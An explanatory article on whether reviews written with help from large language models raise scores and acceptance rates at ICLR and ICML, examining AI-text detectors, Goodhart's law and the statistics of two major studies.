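# Do AI-written peer reviews inflate scores, and does that change which papers are accepted?

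## How review scores decide acceptance, and what Goodhart's law predicts

In peer review, researchers judge one another's papers before a journal or conference publishes them. Machine learning conferences review full papers, and researchers often rate these conferences as highly as journals, or higher. Since ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, many reviewers have used large language models (software trained on very large amounts of text to produce text) to polish their reviews, help form them, or write them outright. Each review also includes a score, which helps decide whether the conference accepts the paper. Score inflation means giving a paper a higher score than human reviewers would. If using a model inflates scores, some papers may be accepted because a reviewer used one.

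Most of the evidence comes from two conferences. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) publishes its reviews, even for rejected papers, which is why so many studies use it. The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) ran an experiment on its reviewers in 2026.

### One paper's path through a conference

After authors submitted papers to ICML in January 2026, reviewers "bid" on the ones they wanted to read, and the organisers matched papers to reviewers. ICML told its area chairs, the senior committee members who each handle a batch of papers, to check that every paper had four qualified reviewers and received at least three good reviews. Many reviewers had papers of their own in the same competition, because ICML requires qualified authors to review. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports 90,822 reviews by 17,310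 reviewers in the main track, an average of about five each.

On the form, reviewers write a summary, list strengths and weaknesses, and rate soundness, presentation, significance and originality from 1 to 4. They also give an overall recommendation from 1 to 6 and a confidence rating from 1 to 5. Reviewers have four weeks, and emergency reviewers supply missing reviews over the following eleven days. The authors then see the reviews and reply, the reviewer may answer, and the authors may answer once more. ICML also required each reviewer to justify the final recommendation in writing at the end. ICLR runs a similar exchange, during which authors can revise the paper.

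Reviewers can change their ratings after reading the authors' reply and each other's reviews, but OpenReview, the website that hosts the process, overwrites the old rating. Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026), in *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?*, could therefore see only final ratings. This probably has a modest effect on their findings, since they cite earlier work in which 75 to 81% of reviews never changed.

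The area chair reads all this and writes a metareview, a summary with a recommendation to accept or reject. Senior area chairs and program chairs compare recommendations across the conference and make the final decisions, which also depend considerably on chance.

Officially, the average score does not decide acceptance. ICML asked area chairs to rely on the content of the reviews instead of averages. But an area chair in 2026 had about 14 papers to handle, and scores are the quickest way to sort them. In 2024, the ICLR chairs said they would identify borderline papers, those close to the level where acceptance becomes likely, mainly by the scores and their spread, which they called "a good proxy". Accepted papers that year averaged 6.44 and rejected ones 4.73, according to Paper Copilot's *iclr 2026 statistics*. This gap shows that scores and acceptance are closely related, but it does not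 prove that scores determine decisions, because it would also appear if chairs ignored the scores and simply agreed with the reviewers. *A Retrospective on the ICLR 2026 Review Process* (ICLR, 2026) reported that acceptance followed reviewers' opinions much as in earlier years, although the chairs had changed the metareview process.

### Why acceptance is a contest

Neither ICLR nor ICML announces an acceptance quota. ICLR told its area chairs in 2024 that it did not want to fit decisions to a curve, and ICML asks its area chairs to avoid phrases like "only accept if there is enough space". Even so, the share of papers accepted changes fairly little. Paper Copilot's *ICML statistics* give 30.5% of 9,653 submissions for 2024 and 26.9% of 12,107 for 2025. In 2026 ICML accepted 26.6% of 24,661, so the share fell by about four points while submissions grew to about two and a half times their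 2024 number. ICLR's share fell from 30.9% in 2024 to 27.0% in 2026, when it accepted 5,343 of 19,809 papers, according to Paper Copilot's *ICLR 2026 Venue Overview*.

The more natural explanation for this steadiness seems to be that chairs have a rough programme size in mind, though unchanged submission quality could also explain it. If so, papers compete with each other and only their order matters. If every reviewer gave one point more, the acceptance threshold would rise by a point and the same papers would get in. But if only some papers gained half a point, each one lifted over the threshold would push another out.

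### What the numbers mean

ICLR's 2024 review scale allowed scores of 1, 3, 5, 6, 8 and 10. Russo Latona, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) explain in *The AI Review Lottery* that 5 was just below the acceptance threshold and 6 just above it. If a paper has four reviews, raising one score from 5 to 6 moves that score across the threshold and adds a quarter of a point to the paper's average, while raising one from 3 to 5 adds half a point but leaves that score below the threshold.

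ICML's 2026 scale used every whole number from 1 to 6. A 4 ("weak accept") meant a technically solid paper with some weaknesses that limit its impact, and a 3 ("weak reject") meant a paper whose weaknesses outweigh its clear merits. The form asked reviewers to use both scores sparingly.

A shift of 0.1 points is therefore larger relative to the spread of scores at ICML 2026 than at ICLR 2024. The standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of papers' average scores was roughly 0.72 at ICML and 1.26 at ICLR, so the shift is about 14% of the spread at ICML and 8% at ICLR. Even within one scale, averaging scores assumes that the steps between them are equally wide, which nobody has established.

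### Three ways to use a model

A reviewer can write the review and have a model polish the wording, ask a model to help identify weaknesses and decide what to raise or ask the authors, or give a model the paper and submit what it writes. Here, *AI-assisted review* means any review that a human reviewer submits and whose text shows a model's involvement, from polishing to drafting. In a *fully generated review*, a model alone writes the text and usually assigns the score.

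A reviewer who uses a model to polish a review has normally already reached a verdict, so the model has no obvious way to raise the rating, even if it softens the prose. But a model that supplies the list of weaknesses can affect the rating by leaving some out.

ICML tried to separate polishing from judging in its rules for 2026. Under the more permissive of its two policies, reviewers could ask a model to clarify a passage, explain background concepts, find related work and polish the final text, but not to summarise the paper, list strengths and weaknesses, outline the review or suggest questions. The distinction is not always clear, since a few clarifying questions in a row come close to a summary. In the survey that Kim and colleagues ran afterwards, reviewers most often reported using models to polish their own text (73.8%) and to understand the paper (66.5%).

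### How detectors work

Reviewers rarely disclose their use of AI, so most studies infer it from the text with a detector, which is software that estimates whether a language model wrote a text, or how much of it. Detectors come in two kinds.

GPTZero and Pangram are commercial classifiers trained on large collections of human and machine text. They label each document, for example as "AI", "mixed" or "human". Saha, Juneja and colleagues (2026), in *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable*, tested both on reviews of known origin. They took human reviews written in 2017 or earlier and had models polish them, expand their main points, or write new reviews from the submitted paper alone. The table gives the share of reviews that each detector labelled "AI" outright. The machine text came from a varied set of models and prompts.

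| How the review came about | Pangram | GPTZero |
|---|---|---|
| Human only | 0.0% | 1.0% |
| Human, polished by a model | 3.1% | 3.4% |
| Model text expanded from a human's main points | 92.6% | 89.4% |
| Model text from the paper and the reviewing guidelines | 97.0% | 96.0% |

Pangram and GPTZero both do well on reviews written entirely by a person or entirely by AI. But both nearly always label expanded reviews as AI, which is a problem for a study of scores because a person supplied the verdict and presumably the score. The detectors differ on polished reviews. Pangram labelled 74.7% of them "human", while GPTZero labelled only 10.5% "human" and most of the rest "mixed". Two studies that use different detectors may therefore compare quite different groups of reviews under the same name.

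The other kind of detector counts words. Liang, Izzo and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale*, noticed that certain adjectives had suddenly become common in ICLR 2024 reviews: "commendable" appeared about ten times as often as before and "meticulous" about 35 times. They took ICLR reviews from 2018 to 2022 as human text, had a model review papers under the same instructions, and recorded how often each adjective turned up in a sentence of either kind. Their model treats the sentences of a new collection as draws from a mixture,

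$$(1-\alpha)P + \alpha Q,$$

where $P$ describes human sentences, $Q$ describes machine sentences, and $\alpha$ is the machine-written share. The method picks the $\alpha$ that makes the observed adjectives most probable.

As a simplified example, suppose one adjective occurs in 1 of every 1,000 human-written sentences and 30 of every 1,000 machine-written sentences. If it occurs in 4 of every 1,000 sentences in a new collection, the machine-written share is about (4 − 1)/(30 − 1), or 10%. The real method combines evidence from all non-technical adjectives.

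Liang and colleagues tested their method on mixtures of ICLR 2023 reviews and machine-written text in known proportions, and their estimates of the machine-written share were off by less than 1.8 percentage points. Having a model lightly proofread reviews barely changed the estimates, but having it expand an outline into a full review did change them. They estimated that 10.6% of sentences in ICLR 2024 reviews were machine-written, compared with 1.6% the year before, when the true figure should have been close to zero.

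That figure describes a whole conference, but Sharma and colleagues apply the method to single reviews and count a review as AI-assisted when its estimated AI share exceeds 15%. One review contains few of the adjectives that suggest AI writing, so individual labels are bound to be much less reliable than the conference-wide estimate.

### What wrong labels do to a comparison

Detectors make two kinds of mistake: false positives, where they flag human text, and missed cases. Suppose AI-assisted reviews really score $d$ points higher. Let a fraction $f$ of the flagged reviews be human after all, and let a fraction $m$ of the unflagged ones be AI-assisted. If the mistakes have nothing to do with the score, the flagged group averages $(1-f)d$ above the human level and the unflagged group $md$ above it, so the study finds a gap of

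$$(1-f-m)\,d.$$

If the true gap is 0.30, $f$ is 10% and $m$ is 20%, the measured gap is 0.21. Labelling errors of this sort make inflation look smaller than it is.

The more worrying possibility is that the detector's mistakes do depend on the score. A human reviewer who likes a paper may use more words of praise, such as "commendable", than one who dislikes it, and a detector that relies on those words could wrongly flag the favorable review. The AI group would then score higher even if humans had written every review in it. Comparing two reviews of the same paper removes differences between papers but not this bias. Russo Latona and colleagues subtract the false-positive rate of earlier years when they estimate how common AI-assisted reviews were, but this corrects only the total and leaves the wrongly flagged reviews in the group. A better check would be to run the detector on reviews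 from before ChatGPT and see whether the ones it flags score higher there too.

### Goodhart's law

Acceptance depends on review scores, which stand in for a paper's quality because nobody can observe quality directly. The economist Charles Goodhart warned in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse once someone uses them for control. Applied to measures, this means that one that tracks a goal tends to track it less well once people aim at it or select on it. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) quotes the popular version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", in which "ceases" is too strong for most cases. The paper also separates a weak law, under which pushing the measure too far is merely useless for the goal, from a strong one, under which it does harm.

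Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four mechanisms.

*Regressional* Goodhart arises from noise alone. Write the score as $M = G + \text{noise}$, where $G$ is the paper's quality. Selecting papers with high $M$ favors lucky papers as well as good ones. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting basketball players by height alone. Suppose the average paper scores 3.3, noise accounts for half of the variance in scores, and quality and noise both follow bell-shaped distributions. A paper that scores 4.5 then has an expected quality of only 3.9. Manheim and Garrabrant regard this effect as unavoidable for any inexact measure.

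*Extremal* Goodhart occurs when selection favors values of a measure so extreme that its usual relationship to quality no longer holds. Among ordinary submissions, fewer listed weaknesses probably means a better paper. But a conference that accepted only papers with no listed weaknesses might end up with timid papers, or with papers that nobody had read closely.

*Causal* Goodhart happens when people act on something that correlates with quality but doesn't cause it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of answer length. Informative answers tend to be long, so length correlates with quality, but selecting for length produces longer answers that are no better. Similarly, a conference that set a minimum review length because its best reviews were long would get padded reviews.

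*Adversarial* Goodhart involves other people with goals of their own. In *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for self-ranking in reviews*, Su and Su warn that noisy scores encourage authors to submit more borderline papers, hoping that some will score well by chance. These authors exploit the regressional effect and make it worse. Manheim and Garrabrant expressly allow for adversarial and regressional effects to combine.

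The blog post *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* objects that the first category, regressional Goodhart, does not feel like anything the original law was about. The objection is partly fair, because it is easy to call any bad measure a Goodhart problem. A Goodhart effect requires a flawed measure and someone who selects on it or aims at it. If AI-assisted reviews give higher scores, that alone only makes them lenient, and they would be just as lenient if the conference ignored the scores.

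Conferences use review scores to select papers, so the regressional variant applies whenever some papers get more lenient reviews than others. Whether a paper gets a reviewer who relies on a model is partly luck, so any extra points that result add noise to the score. Among papers just above the acceptance line, those with an inflated review are therefore likely to be somewhat weaker on average than those without one. The adversarial variant would apply only if authors learned what a model scores highly and wrote their papers accordingly.

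## ICLR 2024: the first estimate of higher scores and acceptance rates

In May 2024, Russo Latona and colleagues at the Swiss university EPFL published the first estimate of how AI-assisted reviews affect scores and decisions. In three studies of all 28,028 reviews of the 7,404 papers submitted to ICLR that year, they estimated how many reviews showed AI use, compared those reviews with human reviews of the same papers, and checked whether papers with an AI-assisted review were accepted more often than similar papers without one.

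In the abstract of the journal version, published in October 2025, Russo Latona and colleagues report the same main numbers and add open-source detectors to the commercial one they used before. They also drop the word "quasi-experimental", which describes a study that imitates an experiment without random assignment.

### How many reviews showed AI use

Russo Latona and colleagues counted a review as AI-assisted if GPTZero gave a probability below 0.5 that it was written entirely by a human. This includes reviews that mix human and AI writing. Because GPTZero rarely labels an AI-polished review "human", the AI-assisted group probably includes many reviewers who only used AI to polish their wording.

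GPTZero flagged 4,887 reviews, or 17.4%. To estimate how many of these were mistakes, the researchers ran it on ICLR reviews from before ChatGPT, where any flag had to be a false positive. It flagged about 1.7% of them, varying from 2.0% in 2019 to 0.9% in 2023. Subtracting the false positives leaves about 4,428 reviews, or 15.8%. GPTZero's chief technology officer told the researchers that the company had not trained the detector on these old reviews as examples of human text. Such training would have made the false-positive rate look too low.

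Russo Latona and colleagues call 15.8% a lower bound because they did not correct for AI-assisted reviews that GPTZero missed. But the figure also depends on their threshold, and falls to a little over 7% if a review counts only when GPTZero puts the probability of human authorship below 0.05. The 15.8% is a lower bound on AI involvement of any kind, including polishing, and gives little indication of how many reviewers let a model do the reviewing.

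The figure is broadly consistent with the separate estimate by Liang and colleagues, who put the machine-written share of ICLR 2024 review text at 10.6%, although their estimate counts sentences rather than reviews. NISO's *Peer Review for AI Researchers (as Handled by Chatbots)* (2024), a digest from a US standards organisation, quotes a press report that AI content appeared in "roughly 11 percent to 16 percent of reviews", which seems to combine the two estimates.

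At least one review was flagged for 49.4% of papers. Papers had 3.8 reviews on average, so random assignment of the flagged reviews would have given about 51% of papers at least one. The two figures are close, which suggests that AI-assisted reviews were not concentrated on particular papers. This fits the "lottery" in the study's title, although slightly better or worse papers may still have been more likely to receive them.

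### Comparing reviews of the same paper

Russo Latona and colleagues compared AI-assisted and human reviews of the same paper. They took the 3,357 papers with at least one AI-assisted review and at least two human ones, and subtracted a human score from an AI-assisted score for each paper. Comparing average scores across all reviews would have mixed the effect of AI with differences between papers. For example, if reviewers used AI more often on applied papers, and applied papers scored higher anyway, AI-assisted reviews would have higher average scores even if AI had no effect on scoring.

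AI-assisted reviews scored an estimated 0.14 points higher on average on ICLR's scale from 1 to 10. The 95% confidence interval, a range of values reasonably compatible with the data, runs from 0.08 to 0.19. Reviewers cannot give fractions of a point, so the increase must come from some reviews scoring at least a full point higher. For example, one in seven AI-assisted reviews might have had a score of 6 where a human reviewer would have given a 5, with the rest unchanged.

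The second human review serves as a reference for roughly how good the paper is, so the researchers can see whether the gap differs between weak and strong papers. Sorting papers by the human score already in the comparison would create a false pattern. Papers with an unusually harsh human review would end up in the low group, and almost any other review would look generous next to it, whether or not its writer had used AI. The reference review has its own errors, but its score isn't used to calculate the gap.

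The gap was positive across the range of reference scores. It was 0.45 points for papers to which the reference reviewer gave a 1, the lowest possible score. The 2024 data alone are only slight evidence that AI-assisted reviews are especially lenient toward weak papers, because few papers get a 1 and the confidence interval, 0.13 to 0.78, overlaps with the interval for all papers. Sharma and colleagues later found this pattern in a larger analysis.

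### Why 53.4% and 14.4% are the same result

Russo Latona and colleagues repeated the comparison with a *proportional odds model* to avoid treating the steps of the scale as equally wide. This model uses only the order of the scores.

The model works with the odds that a review scores above some cut-off. If 40% of human reviews score above 5, the odds are 40 to 60, or 0.67. ICLR's six scores give five possible cut-offs $a$ (1, 3, 5, 6 and 8), and the model assumes that AI assistance multiplies the odds by the same factor at each of them:

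$$\frac{\Pr(r>a \mid \text{AI-assisted})}{\Pr(r\le a \mid \text{AI-assisted})} = e^{\gamma}\cdot\frac{\Pr(r>a \mid \text{human})}{\Pr(r\le a \mid \text{human})}$$

Here $r$ is the score and $e^{\gamma}$ is the factor, estimated at about 1.144. In the example, this factor raises the odds from 0.67 to 0.76, so about 43% of AI-assisted reviews would score above 5 instead of 40%.

Russo Latona and colleagues then apply this factor to pairs of reviews of the same paper, one AI-assisted and one human, that gave different scores. If the odds that the AI-assisted review has the higher score are 1.144 to 1, the probability is 1.144/2.144, or 53.4%. Out of 1,000 such pairs, the AI-assisted review would be higher in 534 and the human review in 466. The "+14.4%" in the abstract is how much larger the first number is than the second, apart from rounding. It does not mean that scores were 14.4% higher,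 or that AI-assisted reviews had the higher score 14.4 percentage points more often (the difference is 6.8 points). Pairs with equal scores are common on a six-point scale, so the difference across all pairs is smaller than 6.8 points.

The conversion to a percentage is exact only when there are two possible scores. With six, it slightly overstates the percentage, probably by about half a percentage point or less. The appendix also lists a slightly larger coefficient than the main text, $\gamma = 0.146$, which would give 53.7%, but neither difference changes the overall result.

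The main text gives a p-value of 0.002, which means that a difference at least this large would turn up about twice in 1,000 tries if AI-assisted and human reviews scored alike. The appendix gives a far smaller p-value, but the same review can appear several times in its table, which has 19,332 observations from only 3,357 papers. The more cautious 0.002 is therefore better to quote.

### The effect on acceptance

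Higher scores would change few decisions if AI-assisted reviews went mostly to papers that were certain to be rejected or accepted. For the third study, Russo Latona and colleagues took each paper with exactly one AI-assisted review and looked for a "twin" with the same number of reviews, all of them human. All but one of the twin's scores had to be identical to the first paper's human scores.

For example, suppose a paper has human scores of 6 and 5 and an AI-assisted score of 8. Its twin must also have human scores of 6 and 5, but its third human score can be anything. The study leaves this last score free because a higher score is one way an AI-assisted review could help a paper. A better-written or longer review might also persuade the area chair at the same score, and the study cannot separate these two effects.

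Many papers usually qualify as twins, so the researchers chose the one whose abstract and reviews were most similar in content, which they measured by comparing lists of numbers that a language model produced from the text. They found twins for 2,580 of 2,619 papers. Twins have exactly matching scores but only loosely similar content. In one of the pairs they print, a theoretical paper on offline reinforcement learning (learning to act from recorded data) is matched with a paper that uses reinforcement learning to speed up a solver for optimisation problems. Only 19.6% of the pairs shared a keyword, though this is far higher than the 1.0% for random pairs.

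ICLR accepted 37.0% of the twins with only human reviews and about 40% of the papers with an AI-assisted review. The difference is 3.1 percentage points (p = 0.024). Its standard error implies a confidence interval from about 0.3 to 5.8 points, so the true effect could be close to zero or nearly twice the estimate.

The most quoted result is for borderline papers, which Russo Latona and colleagues define as those whose shared human scores average between 5 and 6. For these papers, an AI-assisted review was associated with an acceptance rate of 78.5% rather than 73.6%, a difference of 4.9 percentage points. That is a 31% increase in the odds of acceptance (from about 2.8 to about 3.6), or a 7% relative increase in the chance of acceptance. The difference in percentage points is the figure that matters to an author, although the 31% sounds more dramatic.

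The regression tables in the appendix give results for every group of papers:

| Average of the shared human scores | Accepted with human reviews only | Change with an AI-assisted review (percentage points) | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | 21.4% | −1.4 | 0.84 |
| 2 to 3 | 15.5% | +3.0 | 0.30 |
| 3 to 4 | 15.7% | +4.3 | 0.07 |
| 4 to 5 | 26.2% | +1.1 | 0.61 |
| 5 to 6 | 73.6% | +4.9 | 0.02 |
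| 6 to 7 | 97.0% | −1.5 | 0.83 |
| 7 to 8 | 100% | 0.0 | 1.00 |

The effect is less concentrated on borderline papers than the headline result suggests. The estimated benefit is larger for papers scoring between 3 and 4 than for those between 4 and 5, the opposite of what we would expect if an extra fraction of a point mattered most near the acceptance threshold. Only one of the seven groups shows an effect that is significant at the 5% level. One such result in seven tests is fairly weak evidence, although the researchers had a good reason to expect the effect in that group.

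The acceptance rates at the top of the table are also strange. If three of a paper's four reviews average just under 2, its overall average can only reach about 4, even if the fourth reviewer gives it a 10. Yet ICLR apparently accepted a fifth of such papers, in a year when accepted papers averaged 6.44. Most people also wouldn't call a group borderline if about three-quarters of its papers were accepted. The most likely explanation seems to be an error in how the analysis groups the papers. (The appendix has at least one error, since its linear regression table swaps the base rates of the groups from 3 to 4 and from 4 to 5. The rates above are from the logistic regression, which agrees with the reported effects.) The 4.9-point estimate therefore deserves less trust than the overall estimate of 3.1, which does not depend on the groups.

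Both estimates also look large compared with the score gap, since an extra 0.14 points on one of four reviews raises a paper's average by only 0.035 points.

### Did AI use cause the difference?

Comparing reviews of the same paper doesn't control for differences between reviewers. Reviewers chose whether to use AI, and those who did may have been more generous to begin with.

There is good evidence that reviewers who use AI differ from other reviewers in other ways. Liang and colleagues found more AI-written text in reviews submitted within three days of the deadline, in reviews whose writers rated their own confidence at 2 or below out of 5, and in reviews without the phrase "et al.", a rough sign of whether a reviewer cites other work. Reviewers who replied less to authors also used more AI-written text. So the typical AI-assisted review seems to come from someone who is rushed or unsure.

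This could push the score in either direction. A reviewer who does not understand a paper well may hesitate to reject it and give it a 6, with or without AI. In that case, part of the 0.14 comes from the reviewer's uncertainty. Reviewers who skip the discussion never raise their scores after a convincing reply, which would make AI-assisted reviews look too harsh. Russo Latona and colleagues had every reviewer's confidence rating but did not include it in their model of scores. Comparing reviews with equal confidence would have been an easy but partial check.

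A better design would compare AI-assisted and human reviews by the same person, but ICLR's reviewers are anonymous. Their anonymity also means the analysis can allow for related errors only within a paper, not across papers reviewed by the same person. According to NISO, ICLR 2024 had nearly 9,000 reviewers, who averaged three papers each, so one lenient reviewer who always uses AI can affect the comparison for three papers. The reported confidence intervals are therefore probably somewhat too narrow.

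The acceptance study rests on the stronger assumption that nothing unmeasured affects both a paper's chance of getting an AI-assisted review and its chance of acceptance. Russo Latona and colleagues tested how badly this assumption could fail before the result for borderline papers stopped being statistically significant. They express the limit as a ratio, $\Gamma$, of 1.07. This means the result stays significant as long as each paper in a pair has a probability between 0.48 and 0.52 of being the one with the AI-assisted review, where 0.50 means both are equally likely. A slightly larger imbalance could make the result insignificant if it also favoured acceptance. That is a very small margin for a study in which paired papers often share little more than a broad field. The test does not show that such an imbalance exists, but the acceptance result is clearly the most fragile of the three.

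Matching on the other reviewers' scores could also hide part of a real effect. If an enthusiastic AI-assisted review persuades another reviewer to raise their score from 5 to 6, the paper is matched with one that also has a 6, and the estimate leaves out that increase. Most reviewers never change their scores, so the omitted part is probably small.

### Detector errors and different uses of AI

The correction for false positives implies that about 9% of the flagged reviews were human. If these errors were unrelated to the score, they would shrink the measured gap only slightly. Together with, say, 5% of AI-assisted reviews hidden in the human group, they would reduce a true gap of 0.16 to the observed 0.14.

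It seems unlikely that favorable human reviews wrongly flagged as AI-assisted produced the whole gap. If only 9% of the flagged reviews were human, these would have to score about 1.5 points higher than other reviews of the same papers to create a gap of 0.14. That is almost as large as the average difference between accepted and rejected papers that year, which was 1.7 points. A subtler bias is harder to rule out. If GPTZero detects AI-assisted praise more easily than AI-assisted criticism, harsher AI-assisted reviews are counted as human, and the gap is overestimated.

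Russo Latona and colleagues repeated all three studies with nine stricter thresholds, from 0.05 to 0.45, and the effects on scores and acceptance remained. This makes it less likely that borderline labels explain the results. The check is less informative about how reviewers used AI, because GPTZero's probability measures the detector's confidence, not how much of the review a model wrote or whether the model influenced the score.

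The 0.14-point gap is therefore an average over quite different practices. Russo Latona and colleagues suggest that reviewers who paste in a model's review may change outcomes, while those who only polish their own do not. If half of the flagged reviewers only polished, and polishing has no effect, the gap for the other half would be 0.28 points. In that case, a conference that banned polishing because of the 0.14 gap might achieve nothing. Separating the two effects would require asking reviewers how they used the model, and the researchers recommend interviews and surveys to do so.

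They are also careful about extending the result to other conferences, few of which publish the data that the method needs. Their reason for expecting something similar elsewhere is that the same people review for several conferences. They compared the published lists of reviewers by name for ICLR 2024 and NeurIPS 2023, another large machine learning conference, and found that 53.4% of the people on either list were on both. (The share of unequal pairs is also 53.4%, by coincidence.) The overlap with ICML 2023 was 31.2%, and with AISTATS 2024, a smaller conference on statistics and AI, it was 7.6%.

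Russo Latona and colleagues also had no measure of a paper's quality apart from human scores, and they did not assess whether AI-assisted reviews were better or worse than human ones. They point out that a model may have turned short, careless reviews into long, fluent ones. AI-assisted reviews gave higher scores than human reviews of the same papers, but human reviewers also make mistakes, and some of the papers that gained a point may have deserved it.

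## ICLR 2024 and 2025: leniency concentrated on weaker papers

In January 2026, Sharma and colleagues extended the comparison to a second year of ICLR reviews and asked whether AI-assisted reviews are especially lenient toward papers whose authors also used AI. Their data contain over 125,000 paper-review pairs from ICLR 2024 and 2025, NeurIPS 2024 and 2025, and ICML 2025. About 75,000 of the pairs and nearly all the rejected papers come from ICLR.

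### How they identified AI-assisted papers and reviews

Sharma and colleagues applied Liang and colleagues' word-counting method, with a 15% threshold, to both papers and reviews. They classified 15.5% of ICLR reviews as AI-assisted in 2024 and 26.7% in 2025. Only about 3% of the ICLR paper-review pairs included an AI-assisted paper.

Liang and colleagues used reviews to learn which words are typical of human and machine text. Sharma and colleagues instead used existing word frequencies from computer science abstracts and machine paraphrases of them. Abstracts and reviews differ in vocabulary, which is one more reason to expect some individual reviews to be mislabeled.

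ICML 2025 offers a rough check on the detection method because, according to Kim and colleagues, the conference banned reviewers from using language models. The method still labels 18.8% of its reviews AI-assisted. Some reviewers surely ignored the ban, but some of these labels are very likely wrong.

### From raw averages to reviews of the same paper

At ICLR, AI-assisted reviews rated human-written papers 0.25 points higher than human reviews did, and AI-assisted papers 0.63 points higher. AI-assisted reviews therefore appear to favour AI-assisted papers by 0.38 points.

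Sharma and colleagues first adjusted for research area, since some areas get higher scores than others and may also attract more AI use. They fitted the regression

$$Y_{ij} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 X_i + \beta_2 T_{ij} + \beta_3 X_i T_{ij} + \gamma' Z_i + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

where $Y_{ij}$ is the rating that review $j$ gives paper $i$. $X_i$ is 1 for an AI-assisted paper and 0 otherwise, $T_{ij}$ does the same for the review, $Z_i$ records the research area, and $\varepsilon_{ij}$ is whatever the model leaves unexplained.

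| Coefficient | Meaning | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| $\beta_0$ | Human review of a human-written paper on causal reasoning, the baseline area | 5.145 |
| $\beta_1$ | Change in human reviewers' ratings if the paper is AI-assisted | −0.962 |
| $\beta_2$ | Change if the review is AI-assisted and the paper is human-written | +0.253 |
| $\beta_3$ | Further change if both are AI-assisted | +0.376 |

In the baseline area, the expected score for an AI-assisted paper is about 4.18 from a human review and 4.81 from an AI-assisted review. Both scores are below the 5.15 that a human-written paper gets from a human reviewer.

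Adjusting for area barely changed the apparent favouritism, which fell from 0.38 to 0.376 (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.53). But the regression still compares reviews of different papers, and papers in the same area differ greatly in quality.

Sharma and colleagues therefore compared ratings of the same paper, using the 10,945 ICLR papers that had both human and AI-assisted reviews. Ratings from AI-assisted reviews were higher by 0.244 points for human-written papers and by 0.340 points for AI-assisted papers. The difference between these gaps, 0.096, has a p-value of 0.058 in a one-sided test, which checks only for extra leniency toward AI-assisted papers. A two-sided test would give roughly 0.12.

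For human-written papers, the result is almost the same as the regression's 0.253. Good and bad human-written papers therefore seem to have received AI-assisted reviews about equally often, which fits the "lottery" of 2024. For AI-assisted papers, the gap fell from 0.629 to 0.340, so nearly half of the original gap came from comparing different papers.

The remaining difference of 0.096 points is very uncertain because only 405 of the papers were AI-assisted. Russo Latona and colleagues' confidence interval for ICLR 2024 implies that the gap has a standard deviation of about 1.6 points across papers. If that also holds here, the margin of error is about ±0.16 points, so the data are compatible with both no favouritism and favouritism of a quarter of a point.

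### Sorting papers by a held-out review

Sharma and colleagues doubt that even the 0.096 is favouritism. Like Russo Latona and colleagues, they held out one human review of each paper to measure its quality, then compared the other reviews within each quality group. The last column of the table shows how much more lenient AI-assisted reviewers were toward AI-assisted papers than toward human-written ones.

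| Held-out human rating | AI-assisted papers | Human-written papers | Extra leniency toward AI-assisted papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 or below | 173 | 2,595 | +0.038 |
| 5 | 66 | 2,723 | +0.082 |
| 6 | 65 | 2,831 | −0.090 |
| 8 or above | 29 | 1,287 | +0.369 |

None of the four differences is statistically significant, and the one large figure comes from only 29 AI-assisted papers.

AI-assisted reviews are more lenient toward weaker papers, whether or not those papers were written with AI assistance. In the lowest quality group, scores from AI-assisted reviews averaged 0.4 to 0.5 points higher than those from human reviews. The gap shrinks as quality rises and is close to zero for strong papers. AI-assisted papers benefit from this leniency more often because 52% of them are in the lowest group, compared with about 28% of human-written papers.

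A rough calculation suggests that this explains most of the 0.096. If AI-assisted reviews are 0.45 points too generous to every paper in the lowest group, the gap in the other groups must average about 0.17 to produce the average of 0.244 over all human-written papers. Applying the same two gaps to the mix of AI-assisted papers gives an average of about 0.31, so a difference of about 0.07 would arise without any favouritism. Under the same assumption, the leniency can't be confined to the weakest papers, because the average over human-written papers would then be only about 0.12.

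One result fits this pattern less well. When Sharma and colleagues ran their regression separately in each group, the apparent favouritism was about 0.5 points for papers with a held-out rating of 5 or 6, and statistically significant. Comparisons within papers give +0.08 and −0.09 in the same two groups, and these figures are more believable because the regression again compares different papers.

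Language models may still favour machine-written papers when they score papers without a human. In the simulations of *LLM-REVal* (2025), model reviewers scored model-written papers higher than matched human-written ones. Two annotators then judged each of the 15 pairs with the largest score gaps, and preferred the human-written paper in 56.7% of cases and the model-written one in 33.3%. Fifteen extreme pairs are a small sample, and the simulations tested papers written by a model, not papers that people wrote with a model's help. Still, the result is a reason not to extend the ICLR finding to reviews in which a model picks the score.

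### How good a measure is one human review?

One human rating is a noisy measure of a paper's quality. Kargaran, Nikeghbal and colleagues (2025), in *Insights from the ICLR Peer Review and Rebuttal Process*, found that two reviewers of the same paper at ICLR 2024 and 2025 differed by about 1.3 points on average, even after discussion. Choosing a different held-out reviewer would often have put a paper in a different group.

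This noise probably weakens the measured pattern of leniency rather than creating it, because the same held-out review sorts the paper for both kinds of reviewer. The lowest group includes some decent papers whose held-out reviewer was harsh, so the leniency toward truly weak papers may be greater than 0.5 points.

The noise is a bigger problem for the test of favouritism. Even within the lowest group, human reviewers rated AI-assisted papers about a point lower than human-written ones. Grouping papers by the held-out rating therefore did not make the two kinds equal in quality, so the comparison within that group still doesn't separate the effect of quality from that of AI use.

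### Ratings changed during the discussion

Most reviewers never change their rating, but nearly all the changes are increases. Kargaran and colleagues saved the ratings when ICLR first released the reviews, before authors replied. Between then and the end of the discussion, the average rating rose from 4.86 to 5.14 in 2024 and from 4.78 to 5.15 in 2025. Both increases are larger than the gap in ratings between AI-assisted and human reviews.

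AI-assisted reviewers may well have revised their ratings less often than other reviewers, since those who skipped the discussion in 2024 tended to use more AI. If so, the final ratings understate how generous they were at first. For example, if AI-assisted reviewers raised their ratings half as much as the average reviewer did in 2025, their ratings rose about 0.19 points less than average. A final gap of 0.25 would then have been about 0.44 initially.

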